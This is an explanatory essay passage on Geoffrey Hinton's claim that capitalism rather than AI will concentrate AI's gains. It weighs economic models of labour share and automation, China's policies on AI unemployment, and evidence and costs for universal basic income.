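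So Anthropic does not yet keep much of what its customers pay. But most of the money goes to companies that own data centres and make chips, and their shareholders are owners of capital too. Anthropic's loss is therefore hardly evidence that workers get the money, though it is good evidence that a successful AI developer can fail to make a profit.

Investors nevertheless expect very large profits later. They valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is roughly 26 times its annualized revenue. To earn a 5% return on that value, Anthropic would need annual profits of nearly $90 billion.

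The investors may be wrong, but the people who already owned the shares have meanwhile become much richer. A funding round valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, the month of Hinton's remark. Some of the increase in its value since then is money that investors have put in, but most of it is a paper gain for founders, employees and earlier investors. Ordinary savers couldn't buy the shares on a stock exchange until November 2026. A few people can therefore become much richer from AI before its developers make any lasting profit.

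Trammell and Patel expect this to become more common. They report that private companies, whose shares the public can't easily buy, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Small savers with an index fund would then miss much of the fastest growth, though they get some of it indirectly when a listed company such as Microsoft owns part of a private one such as OpenAI.

### Scarce human work

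Wages may hold up because people will still want things that only people can provide. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers earn far more, because otherwise they would have left for jobs where machines had raised productivity. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free but can't look after a toddler, families will spend a larger share of their money on childcare, and labour's share of income could even rise. Trammell and Patel accept that this would happen as long as important goods and services still needed human labour.

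In the illustrative economy, workers as a group are as well off as before if roughly 40% of all spending still ends up as workers' pay, down from 60%. This seems possible. Americans already spend around a quarter of national income on health care and education, although only part of that is pay, and Hinton expects people to want far more health care.

There are two reasons for doubt. Former office workers will compete for the same caring and teaching jobs, which will hold down pay there until demand catches up. Rich people also save a larger share of their income, so when money moves from workers to owners, less of it may go on childcare and haircuts and more on data centres. Human work could well prevent a general collapse in wages for as long as it remains scarce.

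### Full automation

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In a December 2025 essay, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated machines, labour became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns fell. In their view, this correction stops once AI and robots can do all the work, because robots can then make more robots. Nearly all income would go to the people who own them.

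Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, for wealth 0.75, and for ownership of listed shares apparently well over 0.9. If all income came from capital, income inequality would move towards the figures for wealth and shares. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have caught up with rich ones mainly by putting cheap labour to better use, a point Trammell and Patel credit to Korinek and Stiglitz. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could keep inequality within bounds.

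Trammell and Patel's essay goes well beyond Hinton on inequality but gives less support to his claim about poverty. It is mostly about how people would fare relative to one another, and a fully automated economy could be so rich that someone with a tiny share of it lived better than most people do today. The quarter of Americans with no wealth would have no such share, so they would depend on redistribution or on what they could still earn by working. Trammell and Patel say they are not predicting when any of this will happen.

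Albrecht's reply, published in January 2026, accepts that AI may raise capital's share but denies that the share must approach 100%. He argues that this would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. Capital could grow that way only if investors kept earning enough to make saving worthwhile, however many machines already existed. He thinks they need perhaps 3% to 5% a year on top of what their machines lose in value.

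That loss could be large. If a machine lasts ten years, an investor who wants 4% has to earn about 14% of its price each year. If better chips make an AI system obsolete in three years, the investor has to earn about 37%. Companies will stop adding machines once the return drops below the required rate, and capital's share may then settle at 60% or 70%. Albrecht adds that Séb Krier, another critic of the essay, also considers a labour share of zero a very special case.

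Obsolescence is an obstacle, but a smaller one than it looks. AI systems become obsolete quickly because their replacements do the same work for much less money. Investors could therefore get far more machine labour every year without increasing their spending.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that debates of this kind often leave key assumptions unstated. One that matters here is that governments and courts will keep protecting everyone's property when a few people, or the machines themselves, have most of the economic power. If they stopped, a small saver's claim to a share of the robots' output might be worth little.

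Hinton's claim requires much less than full automation. In Albrecht's middle case, capital gets 50% to 70% of income, leaving workers 30% to 50%. If AI raised total income by half, workers would be better off with a 50% share and worse off with 30%. So even if Albrecht agreed with Trammell and Patel about the next few decades, it would still be unclear whether most people would be poorer. They disagree about the remedy. Albrecht argues that as long as companies still need workers, a tax on capital would discourage investment and leave workers with fewer machines and lower pay.

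## Whether capitalism rather than AI is the cause

When Hinton said that the outcome he forecast was "not AI's fault", he could have meant that AI is not a moral agent, that it is not a cause, or that a society's institutions, including taxes, labour law, welfare and the ownership of companies, determine how AI affects it.

Today's AI is not morally to blame for inequality, because people make the decisions, such as a manager who closes a call centre. But AI can still be a cause, as heavy rain can cause a flood without being at fault.

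Hinton most likely meant that institutions determine AI's effects. Ma reported that eight weeks after the Financial Times interview, Hinton told Bloomberg TV that the problem lies in "how we organize society". He probably didn't mean that AI plays no causal part, since he predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers.

### How AI and institutions combine

Suppose economists could score a country's inequality from 0 to 100, and knew what the score would be with and without AI. The scores below are invented:

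| | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present institutions | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Redistributive institutions | 30 | 32 | 2 |

AI adds 15 points under present institutions and 2 without them, so its effect depends on the institutions. A country with both AI and present institutions scores 25 points more than one with neither. AI alone accounts for 2 of those points, and present institutions alone for 10. The other 13 appear only when a country has both, and there is no sensible way to divide them between the two causes.

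People can still disagree about the cause because they are asking different questions. Suppose a country's inequality score has risen from 40 to 55 while its institutions stayed the same, and a neighbouring country with the same AI scores 32. AI explains the rise, while institutions explain the difference between the two countries. Hinton's remark makes most sense as an answer about the difference between countries. He thinks AI development won't stop, so he concentrates on what voters can still change. But a worker who lost her job when the software arrived is also right to call AI the cause, because she is asking what changed over time.

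Hinton would be wrong if AI raised inequality from 30 to 45 under redistributive institutions, because it would then add 15 points under either system. His claim needs evidence that the same technology raises inequality less under some institutions than under others.

### Similar technology, different inequality

Earlier technologies provide some evidence that technology alone doesn't determine inequality. Americans and Western Europeans began using computers and the internet at roughly the same time. The World Inequality Report 2018 estimates that the richest 1% received about 10% of income in both places in 1980. By 2016 their share had risen to about 20% in the United States but only 12% in Western Europe. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter find a much smaller American rise, using different assumptions about income missing from tax returns, so the gap may be exaggerated. If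 it is close to that large, computers alone can't explain it.

Research on industrial robots comes closer to the comparison in the table. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment in Germany, which has more robots per worker. German manufacturers kept their existing workers and often moved them to other jobs in the same workplace. Manufacturing employment fell only because companies hired fewer young people, and service jobs made up for the loss.

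Strong unions and works councils may explain why German manufacturers kept their workers, though it may also have helped that Germany exports a lot of cars and makes many of the robots itself. The labour share still fell in the regions most exposed to robots, so German institutions protected jobs better than they protected workers' share of income.

This evidence supports Hinton's claim if he was blaming loosely regulated capitalism, as he most likely was. It does not support blaming capitalism in general, since most companies in Germany are private and try to make a profit.

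AI may also be harder for welfare states to deal with than robots were. Welfare states raise much of their money from taxes on wages and purchases, so they would collect less if wages fell as far as Hinton expects. The 2 points in the table are optimistic unless these countries tax capital much more heavily.

### Taxes that favour machines

Governments also influence how much companies automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that the United States taxes labour too heavily compared with capital, which leads companies to automate more than is good for society. Taxes on software and equipment are especially low, according to MIT Sloan.

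Suppose a worker can do a task for $10 an hour before tax and a machine can do it for $11. If taxes add 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the machine, roughly in line with the paper's estimates, the employer pays $12.50 for the worker and $11.55 for the machine. The employer saves 95 cents an hour by choosing the machine, even though the machine uses $1 more in resources each hour.

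Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible one would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. With around 160 million Americans in work, that would be more than six million jobs. The gain in the labour share would be small compared with its fall of about 11 points since 2000.

They also find that cutting taxes on labour would create far more jobs than the general cuts in capital taxes that Congress made between 2000 and 2018. If lawmakers can't reform the whole system, they recommend an additional tax on automation, because the last few tasks companies automate displace workers without adding much to productivity.

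These estimates rest on uncertain assumptions. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, objected that the results depend on how strongly investors respond to returns. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* assumes that investors supply about 0.67% more capital when the return rises by 1%. An older study that Zwick cites puts the increase at 6% to 14%. If investors are that sensitive, taxing capital would drive away much more investment, and the best tax on capital would be lower.

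In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson replied to the same economists, not to Hinton, from a pro-market position. Albrecht makes the usual argument for the title's claim, that workers with fewer machines earn less. This is a good argument against taxing all machines heavily, but a weaker one against taxing a machine that barely outperforms the person it replaces, because the country loses little output if the company doesn't buy that machine.

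If Acemoglu and colleagues are even roughly right, Congress deserves some of the blame, and it could correct the problem without changing who owns anything. But their figures describe the 2010s, and AI agents may be so cheap that a tax difference of this size hardly affects whether companies automate.

### Who chooses what AI is for

In this remark, Hinton takes AI as given and considers how society distributes its benefits. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that the direction of technology is also a choice. Developers can design machines to take over people's tasks or to help people do new and more valuable ones, and the people with money and power usually decide which. They point out that in Britain, industrial output grew for decades before most workers' wages rose much. Wages grew faster from the middle of the 19th century, when new industries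 needed more workers and those workers gained political power.

If they are right, the table of invented scores is too simple, because it assumes that both societies get the same AI. A country with stronger unions and different taxes might develop AI that helps nurses make diagnoses they could not make before, and put less effort into replacing receptionists. Institutions would then affect inequality by shaping the technology, as well as through taxes and benefits.

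Acemoglu made a similar argument in August 2026 on *Capitalisn't*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast. If the talented people who go into technology wanted to build AI that complements humans, he said, "most of that battle would be won already". This puts a lot of responsibility on what researchers want to build, including researchers in Hinton's own field. Acemoglu does not want to abolish capitalism, and the co-host Bethany McLean said he was trying to save it.

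A general-purpose technology is harder to steer than a specialised one. A model that can draft a contract can help a junior lawyer or replace her, and the law firm decides which. Developers can make one use easier than the other, but they can't build a capable assistant that no employer could use in place of a worker. Employers therefore make much of the choice, and they have to worry about their competitors.

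### The customers every company loses

An employer who dismisses a worker keeps all of the savings but loses few sales, because the worker spent most of her pay at other companies. Those companies bear the rest of the loss, which makes it an externality. If every employer cuts staff, all of them may end up with less business than if none had.

Hinton came close to this argument on Newsnight in January 2026. "If you fire too many people, it's everybody's problem," he said, according to Stellar Moments. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which was not a reply to him, argues that companies would keep cutting staff even if they all saw this coming.

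Their model has *N* identical companies that sell the same product. Each one chooses a fraction of its workers, *α*, to replace with AI. A worker costs *w* and the AI that replaces her costs *c*, so the company saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of their lost pay from new work or benefits. Each replacement therefore costs the industry sales of

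ℓ = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The companies share sales equally, so the one that dismissed the worker loses only ℓ/*N*. Companies automate the easiest tasks first, so replacement gets harder as it goes on, and the extra cost of the next replacement is *kα*. Each company stops when *kα* = *s* − ℓ/*N*. If the companies jointly chose the rate that maximises their total profit, they would stop earlier, at *kα* = *s* − ℓ. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, so it grows with the number of companies.

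In the paper's illustrative case, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. Taking the wage as 1, a company saves 0.7 per replacement and the industry loses 0.35 in sales. If *k* is also 1, the formulas give these results:

| Number of companies | Workers replaced | Workers' income, compared with before AI | Change in profits, as a share of the original wage bill |
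|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 76% | +6.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 63% | +4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 55% | +1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 51% | none |

A monopolist holds back because it bears all the lost sales itself. With very many companies, competition eliminates the entire profit gain, and workers lose about half their income. Every company would do better if they all kept to an agreement to stop at 35%, but each would gain by breaking it, whatever the others did.

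In this model, competition is more to blame than private ownership. With seven companies, giving workers all of the profits would reduce replacement only from 65% to 61%, though those workers would be better off for having the profits. A socialist economy of worker-owned companies could therefore have the same problem if the companies competed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rival companies lose, which comes to 30% of the wage in this example.

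The money saved on wages goes to the owners, who can spend or invest it, but the basic model assumes that they spend none of it on the industry's product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas drop this assumption, the externality disappears if owners spend at least ℓ/*s* of their profits on that product. In the example, that is half, the same share that workers spend. Owners may well spend less than that, because rich people save more of their income than workers do.

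But savings can pay for investment, such as new data centres, and the workers who build them spend their wages. The big technology companies' current building plans are large enough to replace a lot of lost consumer spending. Investment is a less dependable source of demand, though, because companies build data centres expecting that customers will eventually buy the output. Governments can also support demand by spending more, and central banks by cutting interest rates. The model leaves out most of this because it covers a single industry. The paper argues that adding other industries would make the problem worse, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere, but the owners would also spend or invest their money somewhere.

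The paper's measure of the damage also leaves out a benefit to customers, because it counts only money incomes. In the basic version of the model, companies still sell everything they make but at lower prices, which reduces their profits and helps buyers. The authors acknowledge a similar problem in the version where AI raises output. They also say that layoffs have not yet reached the necessary scale, and that they have identified a vulnerability in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

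The trap does not fit easily with Hinton's forecast of a huge rise in profits, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign of it would be mass layoffs together with shrinking profits. The United States currently has neither, and profits are a record share of national income.

If AI became very easy to install, the trap would disappear from the model because companies would replace all their workers even if they could all agree to hold back. In the example, this happens once *k* is 0.35 or less. Profits then rise by at least 17.5% of the original wage bill, and workers lose 70% of their income. This is much closer to what Hinton forecast, but it is a conflict of interest between owners and workers, in which owners would have no selfish reason to want a solution.

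### Other writers on who is to blame

In 1867, Karl Marx made much the same distinction as Hinton. He argued that machinery in itself could shorten the working day and lighten work, but did the opposite because of how capitalists used it. He also complained that economists accused anyone who objected to this use of being against machines altogether.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang revived the idea for AI in 2021, four years before Hinton's remark. He told Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are fears about how capitalism will use it against people. He asked how much anyone would fear AI if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care and generous benefits. This is a good question, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his claim about capitalism, because Denmark is a capitalist country. Danish companies dismiss people fairly easily, and the difference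 is mostly in what happens to those people afterwards.

Some socialists think people overstate technology's effects, both good and bad. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Aaron Benanav argued that demand for workers has been weak mainly because economies have grown more slowly since the 1970s, and that machines contributed little. On this view, Hinton is right to blame capitalism but gives the wrong reason. Benanav wrote before AI could do much office work, so his argument is more useful for explaining the past than for forecasting.

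Defenders of markets reply that capitalism is the reason most people are no longer poor. Some of their best evidence is economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got nearly all the rest. If AI followed this pattern, most people would become richer. A few could still make enormous fortunes if the total value were large enough.

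Hinton has credited capitalism with doing people a lot of good, and he doesn't think it always turns new machines into poverty. The record of wages since the Industrial Revolution is strong evidence that it doesn't. He argues that AI breaks this pattern because it can do both the old jobs and the new ones. But if the same system made most people richer with earlier machines and makes them poorer with AI, then AI has changed the outcome, and the claim that AI isn't at fault looks less convincing. He can answer that capitalism always relied on companies needing workers, and that AI merely exposes this weakness. In that case, capitalism and AI are both causes, as in the table.

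Other critics blame a lack of competition. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2019 that many American industries had become less competitive than their European equivalents, which raised prices and profits and held down wages. His remedy, stronger competition, would probably help customers and workers in most circumstances, but in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model it would make companies automate even more. Both arguments could be right, because the model describes how companies affect one another's sales, while Philippon is concerned with the prices and wages that powerful companies set.

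None of these writers was answering Hinton, unlike Anseel, who discussed his sentence directly.

### Would China handle unemployment better?

On Newsnight Hinton also compared two systems. He said that China's leaders might cope with AI unemployment better than America's current ones, because they see unemployed people as their responsibility, whereas American companies treat the people they dismiss as the government's problem. This again comes from Stellar Moments' summary. (His remark to the Financial Times that China takes AI more seriously was about its dangers in general, not about jobs.)

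Private companies employ most of China's urban workers, so China is an imperfect example of an alternative to capitalism. But its government has much more power over those companies, and has started to use it. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment with 18 tasks, including monitoring job risks and supporting workers who change jobs, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

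Chinese officials are to assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects, and government guidelines urge companies to warn affected workers in advance, Zhang and Fan (2026) report in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*. The government also wants AI to be introduced first in dangerous work and industries short of labour, and more carefully in industries that employ many people, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. The US has no comparable national policy.

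Chinese workers have some legal protection too. *China on AI Job Loss*, by Stephen G., describes a case from December 2025 in which a technology company dismissed an employee because AI could do the job. Beijing's labour authorities held that adopting AI was the company's own decision, not an unforeseeable change that would justify ending the contract. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000. But employers can often avoid such rulings by using short-term contracts or not replacing people who leave, and many workers don't bring a case because they fear it will put off future employers.

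The same government is also trying to spread AI as fast as it can. It wants AI applications to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) reports that the share of industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Chan and Fu interviewed a Beijing programmer whose employer dismissed him and about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could replace human coders. Chinese leaders may worry about unemployment while their own policies add to it.

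China's safety net is also thin. Zhu, in *China's unemployment rate is 5%*, notes that unemployment insurance covers 249 million of about 475 million urban workers. It generally excludes people who resign and graduates who have never had a job. That is a serious gap if AI mainly reduces hiring, as the American data suggest. Only 14.4% of unemployed people received benefits in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *China's Unemployment Insurance Fund Slips Into Deficit as Jobless Claims Rise* (2026). The American figure is usually between a quarter and a third, about twice China's but still low for a rich country.

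Many Chinese people who lose a good job end up driving for a ride-hailing company or delivering food. Zhu gives the example of someone who earned 20,000 yuan a month at a property company and now earns 6,000 to 7,000 as a driver, working more than ten hours a day. The official statistics count this person as employed. If AI pushed millions of office workers into such jobs, China could report low unemployment while most of them became much poorer.

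China has handled large job losses before. Between 2016 and 2020, the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for about 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or roughly 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar amounts. Stephen G. reports that this helped prevent unrest in the mining city of Wuhai, where new chemical companies eventually employed more people than the mines had. He doubts that local governments could do it again, because many are deep in debt and some struggle to pay their own staff.

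The central government could probably afford it. If AI displaced 9% of urban workers over ten years, the share that Joseph Briggs expects in the United States, paying each of them 77,000 yuan would cost about 330 billion yuan a year. That is roughly twice the 161.6 billion yuan that the unemployment fund spent on basic support in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026), but well under 1% of national income. China's leaders have so far been reluctant to give households money on a large scale. Zhu has urged them to hand out trillions of yuan in vouchers to revive consumer spending, which has been weak since the property market collapsed.

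Concern for unemployed people has not made China especially equal either. Its statistics bureau has put the Gini coefficient for income at around 0.47 in recent years, higher than most estimates for the United States. World Bank figures for China are much lower, but they are based largely on consumption. Income tax raises only about 1% of GDP, so it does little to reduce inequality.

Hinton may be right that China's leaders would act sooner, because they fear unrest and can give companies orders. But an American who lost her job today would be more likely than a Chinese worker to receive unemployment benefits. American politicians have also acted quickly when unemployment was high enough to alarm them. In 2020, as it approached 15%, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and sent payments to most households. Poverty fell that year by the Census Bureau's broader measure, which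 counts such payments.

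## Universal basic income in Hinton's argument

Hinton has supported a universal basic income since at least May 2024, but has said for just as long that it would not be enough. He thinks it would keep people who lose their jobs from starving, but would not restore the self-respect they got from work. Coverage of the Financial Times interview focused mostly on the second point, which made it look as if he had turned against the idea.

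### Hinton's statements since 2024

In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, had consulted him, and that he had "advised them that universal basic income was a good idea". The Namibian's *We’ll need universal basic income*, which carries the BBC's report, gives inequality as his reason. He expected AI to increase wealth, but thought the money would go to the rich rather than to the people whose jobs disappeared. A government spokesman said there were "no plans" to introduce a universal basic income.

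That report left out Hinton's reservation. The Substack essay *‘Pipe Dreams’ … the future of work*, by polymathmind, quotes more of the interview. Hinton said he "certainly" believed in basic income but didn't think it was enough. It would stop people starving and let them pay the rent, he said, but "it doesn't solve the self-respect problem".

When Steven Bartlett suggested a basic income on The Diary of a CEO in June 2025, Hinton called it "a good start", but said that for many people dignity is tied up with their job, according to The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). Hinton spent much of the conversation on human extinction, but when Bartlett asked at the end for the biggest threat to human happiness, he named joblessness as an urgent short-term threat. He said people who lose their jobs are "not going to be happy" even with a basic income, because they need to feel useful.

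On 19 August 2025 Hinton was due to appear at a live podcast event about AI and jobs with a Canadian basic income campaign. The advertisement, Common Wealth Canada's *Will AI cause massive job losses?* (2025), quotes his Newsnight remark only as far as "I certainly believe in universal basic income".

Less than three weeks later, Hinton said in the Financial Times interview that a basic income "won't deal with human dignity". Ma wrote that Hinton had "dismissed" Sam Altman's idea. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI is Going to Create Massive Unemployment, Warns AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton* also used "dismissed", and reported him as saying that cash payments can never replace the dignity of work.

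The quoted words don't show that Hinton "dismissed" universal basic income. Someone can say that a policy won't fix a problem and still support it. Hinton may have said something harsher that Ma didn't quote, but the quoted part fits what Hinton had been saying since 2024. It is also strange to call it Altman's idea without mentioning that Hinton had recommended it to the British government 16 months earlier.

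Hinton almost certainly did not change his mind in September 2025, but he did change his emphasis. His current view is less clear. He warned of mass unemployment in the Guardian interview of November 2026, but Sina's translation doesn't mention basic income. The interview was mainly about safety, so the omission is only weak evidence that his support has declined.

British politicians have moved a little closer to Hinton's advice. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* that a minister, Jason Stockwood, called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI.

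### Can money replace the standing people get from work?

Hinton told Bartlett that paying people the same money "just to sit around" would hurt their dignity. Researchers can test this by comparing employed and jobless people who have similar incomes.

The most direct test comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave one group of Rohingya refugees paid work, gave another the same amount of cash without the work, and kept a third as a control, with 745 people in all. Work improved wellbeing substantially more than cash alone did, and 66% of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. This strongly supports Hinton, although people in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their time, so work may matter more to them than to a laid-off accountant in Toronto.

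German surveys support the same conclusion. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same men over several years and found that losing a job reduced the men's satisfaction with life by far more than the lost income could explain.

But another German study, *Changing Identity* (2014) by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, found that long-term unemployed people became happier when they reached retirement, even though little else in their lives changed. They still had no job, but now nobody expected them to have one. Much of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what other people expect. Hinton told Bartlett that he was "unemployed", but this doesn't seem to have damaged his self-respect.

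If expectations matter this much, the dignity problem might shrink in a society where few people worked. In 2003, Andrew Clark reported some sign of this in British data, which showed that unemployment hurt men less in regions where more people were unemployed. Farouk (2024), in *Nobel Winner and Godfather of AI*, responds to Hinton along these lines, using the philosopher André Gorz's view that a basic income needs a cultural change in how people find worth. That change could easily take a generation, too late for a 50-year-old who has built her life around a career.

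In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, the AI scholar Joanna Bryson (2025) raises a different objection, which was not directed at Hinton. She argues that employment provides security because other people depend on the worker. Someone who lives on a basic income may have nobody depending on them, and they depend on a government that can stop paying if it runs short of money. A change in attitudes to work would not solve that problem.

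Hinton's argument about dignity shows that a basic income would be insufficient, but such an income could still be necessary. A person who loses both job and income faces the loss of dignity that concerns Hinton and also can't pay the rent. His argument is therefore not a good reason to withhold the money.

### What the cash trials found

Altman helped to fund the largest American trial of unconditional cash, run by the research organisation OpenResearch from 2020 to 2023. It had 3,000 low-income participants in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 at the start. A random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. (White (2025) writes that all 3,000 received $1,000, but TechSpot correctly mentions both amounts.)

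Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first employment results in July 2024. People who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so their other income fell by roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar. They also spent about $310 a month more, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these effects had faded by the second.

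In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, so the trial mostly tested the effect of removing conditions, not of giving extra money. In the second year, the recipients worked about six days more than the control group. A change to the benefit rules in January 2018 affected the two groups differently, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the basic income.

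Finnish recipients also reported higher life satisfaction, 7.3 out of 10 compared with 6.8 in the control group. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and satisfied recipients may have been more willing to reply.

The trials are good evidence against the fear that people will stop working as soon as they get free money. But Hinton expects people to want jobs and not find them, and then it would hardly matter if a basic income made some of them less keen to look. Participants in both trials lived among people with jobs and could look for one themselves, so the trials are weak evidence of how they would feel if no employer ever needed them again.

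A small, temporary trial also can't show what would happen if everybody got the money. Three thousand people are too few to affect rents or wages across a state, and nobody in Texas had to pay higher taxes to finance the payments. Participants knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. The finding that people with little money spend much of any extra on necessities probably does carry over, and it supports the part of Hinton's view about starving and paying the rent.

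### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion.

The gross cost is about 10% of American GDP, which is around $32 trillion a year, and nearly half of current federal spending. The payment would still be below the official poverty line for a person living alone, which is about $16,000.

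Gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would pay some of the money back in tax. Imagine a country of five adults with a total income of $400,000, which at $80,000 each is not far from the American average. Five basic incomes cost $60,000, and a new tax of 15% on all other income pays for them:

| Income before | New tax | Basic income | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
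| $30,000 | $4,500 | $12,000 | +$7,500 |
| $60,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 | +$3,000 |
| $90,000 | $13,500 | $12,000 | −$1,500 |
| $220,000 | $33,000 | $12,000 | −$21,000 |

The government pays out $60,000, but only $22,500 moves from one person to another. If the whole United States looked like this, the net cost would be about $1.2 trillion, or just under 4% of GDP. Polymathmind's estimate for Britain, half a trillion pounds a year for £1,600 a month per household, is a gross figure and needs the same correction. Everyone would also face an extra 15% tax on each additional dollar they earned, which the net cost doesn't include.

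Now suppose Hinton is right. The two people earning $60,000 and $90,000 lose their jobs to AI, and their $150,000 goes to the fifth person, who owns the AI. Total income is still $400,000, and a 15% tax still covers the payments. But the owner now pays nearly all of the tax, and the net cost almost doubles, to $43,500. After tax and basic income, the owner has $326,500, far more than before AI, while the person who used to earn $90,000 has $12,000. Fully replacing the two workers' lost earnings would take about 40% of the owner's income.

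So a payment of this size would prevent the worst poverty but leave most of the new inequality in place. It would also depend on the government's ability to tax the owner. Critics of basic income add that it could take money from public services without reducing poverty much. That would be a real danger if a government paid for it by abolishing existing benefits, because some disabled people, for example, already receive more than $12,000 a year.

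### Altman's and Musk's proposals

Altman has proposed at least three versions of the idea. The first is ordinary cash, which he has promoted since 2016. He told the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025 that he was still "kind of excited" about it, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*.

The second is shared ownership. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the shares and money to all adult citizens. He estimated that each would get about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming company and land values roughly doubled. After ten years, a large company would have transferred about 22% of its shares to the public, although many people might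 have sold theirs by then.

In May 2024 Altman suggested a third version, "universal basic compute". Everybody would get a share of the computing power of a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or give it to cancer researchers. TechSpot doubted that many people would prefer this to money, and that seems right, because a share would lose value as newer models made GPT-7 obsolete. The proposal would also let people use some of what Hinton called the "means of computation" without giving them any say over it.

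Elon Musk expects AI to do all the work and people to receive a "universal high income" rather than a basic one, but Rogelberg notes that he has given little detail about how it would work. If "high" means $60,000 a year for each American adult, the gross cost would be about $16 trillion, or half of current GDP. In an economy three times as large, it would be about 17% of GDP, so the promise isn't absurd if AI is productive enough. But somebody would still have to collect the money from the companies' owners, of whom Musk is one of the richest. Rogelberg reports that the economist Ioana Marinescu doubts that AI's winners will be willing to pay.

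Musk partly shares Hinton's other concern. In May 2024, the month of Hinton's Newsnight interview, Musk said that when machines can do everything better than people, "the question will really be one of meaning".

### Cash or ownership

Asked in a 2025 interview how to distribute AI's productivity gains evenly, Hinton answered in one word, "Socialism", Quartz reports. A basic income is not socialism in the usual sense, because the same people would still own the data centres and decide what to do with them. That is also true of a negative income tax, a similar policy that pays people with low incomes. Milton Friedman, one of the 20th century's best-known defenders of free markets, supported a negative income tax.

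If capitalism's fault is that the gains go to a few people, a large enough basic income is a good answer. But Hinton's usual complaint is that the pursuit of profit leads companies to do harmful things, and a basic income doesn't change what is profitable. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, for example, a worker who gets the same basic income with or without a job loses the same wages as before if her employer replaces her. Other companies therefore lose the same sales, and employers still automate too much.

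The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) reports that Bernie Sanders told Hinton's audience at Georgetown in November 2025 that the struggle over AI is about "who controls it and who benefits from it". Cash payments such as a basic income address only who benefits. A public wealth fund, which owns shares on behalf of citizens, could address both, because shares come with votes as well as dividends.

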